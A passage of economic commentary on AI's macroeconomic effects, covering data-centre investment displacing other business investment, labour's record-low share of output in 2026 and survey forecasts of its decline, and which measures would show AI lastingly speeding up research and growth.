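American business investment is now at its highest share of GDP since 1982. But Furman's figures show private investment outside data centres and computing falling from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, so some of the spending on data centres and computing has replaced other investment. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. Even spending on that scale would not necessarily mean faster growth, because chips go out of date within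 a few years and companies must spend heavily just to replace them.

Labour's share of output was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. In the survey, which uses a slightly different measure, economists expect a fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and AI experts expect a fall to 40%. The recent decline is consistent with the direction of these forecasts, but its cause is uncertain. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose by 18.7% over the past year, so higher profits may explain part of the decline.

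Research output bears most directly on whether AI speeds up growth, and the economists in the survey agreed that faster research was AI's most promising route to higher GDP. AI's results in mathematics prove that it can do original research, but they don't yet show that growth will accelerate. A burst of research followed by a return to the old pace would raise growth only temporarily, and few theorems lower anyone's costs. More useful measures would be the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability, or the cost of developing a drug that passes its trials. To show a lasting acceleration, both would have to keep improving faster than before, even after researchers everywhere had adopted the same AI tools.
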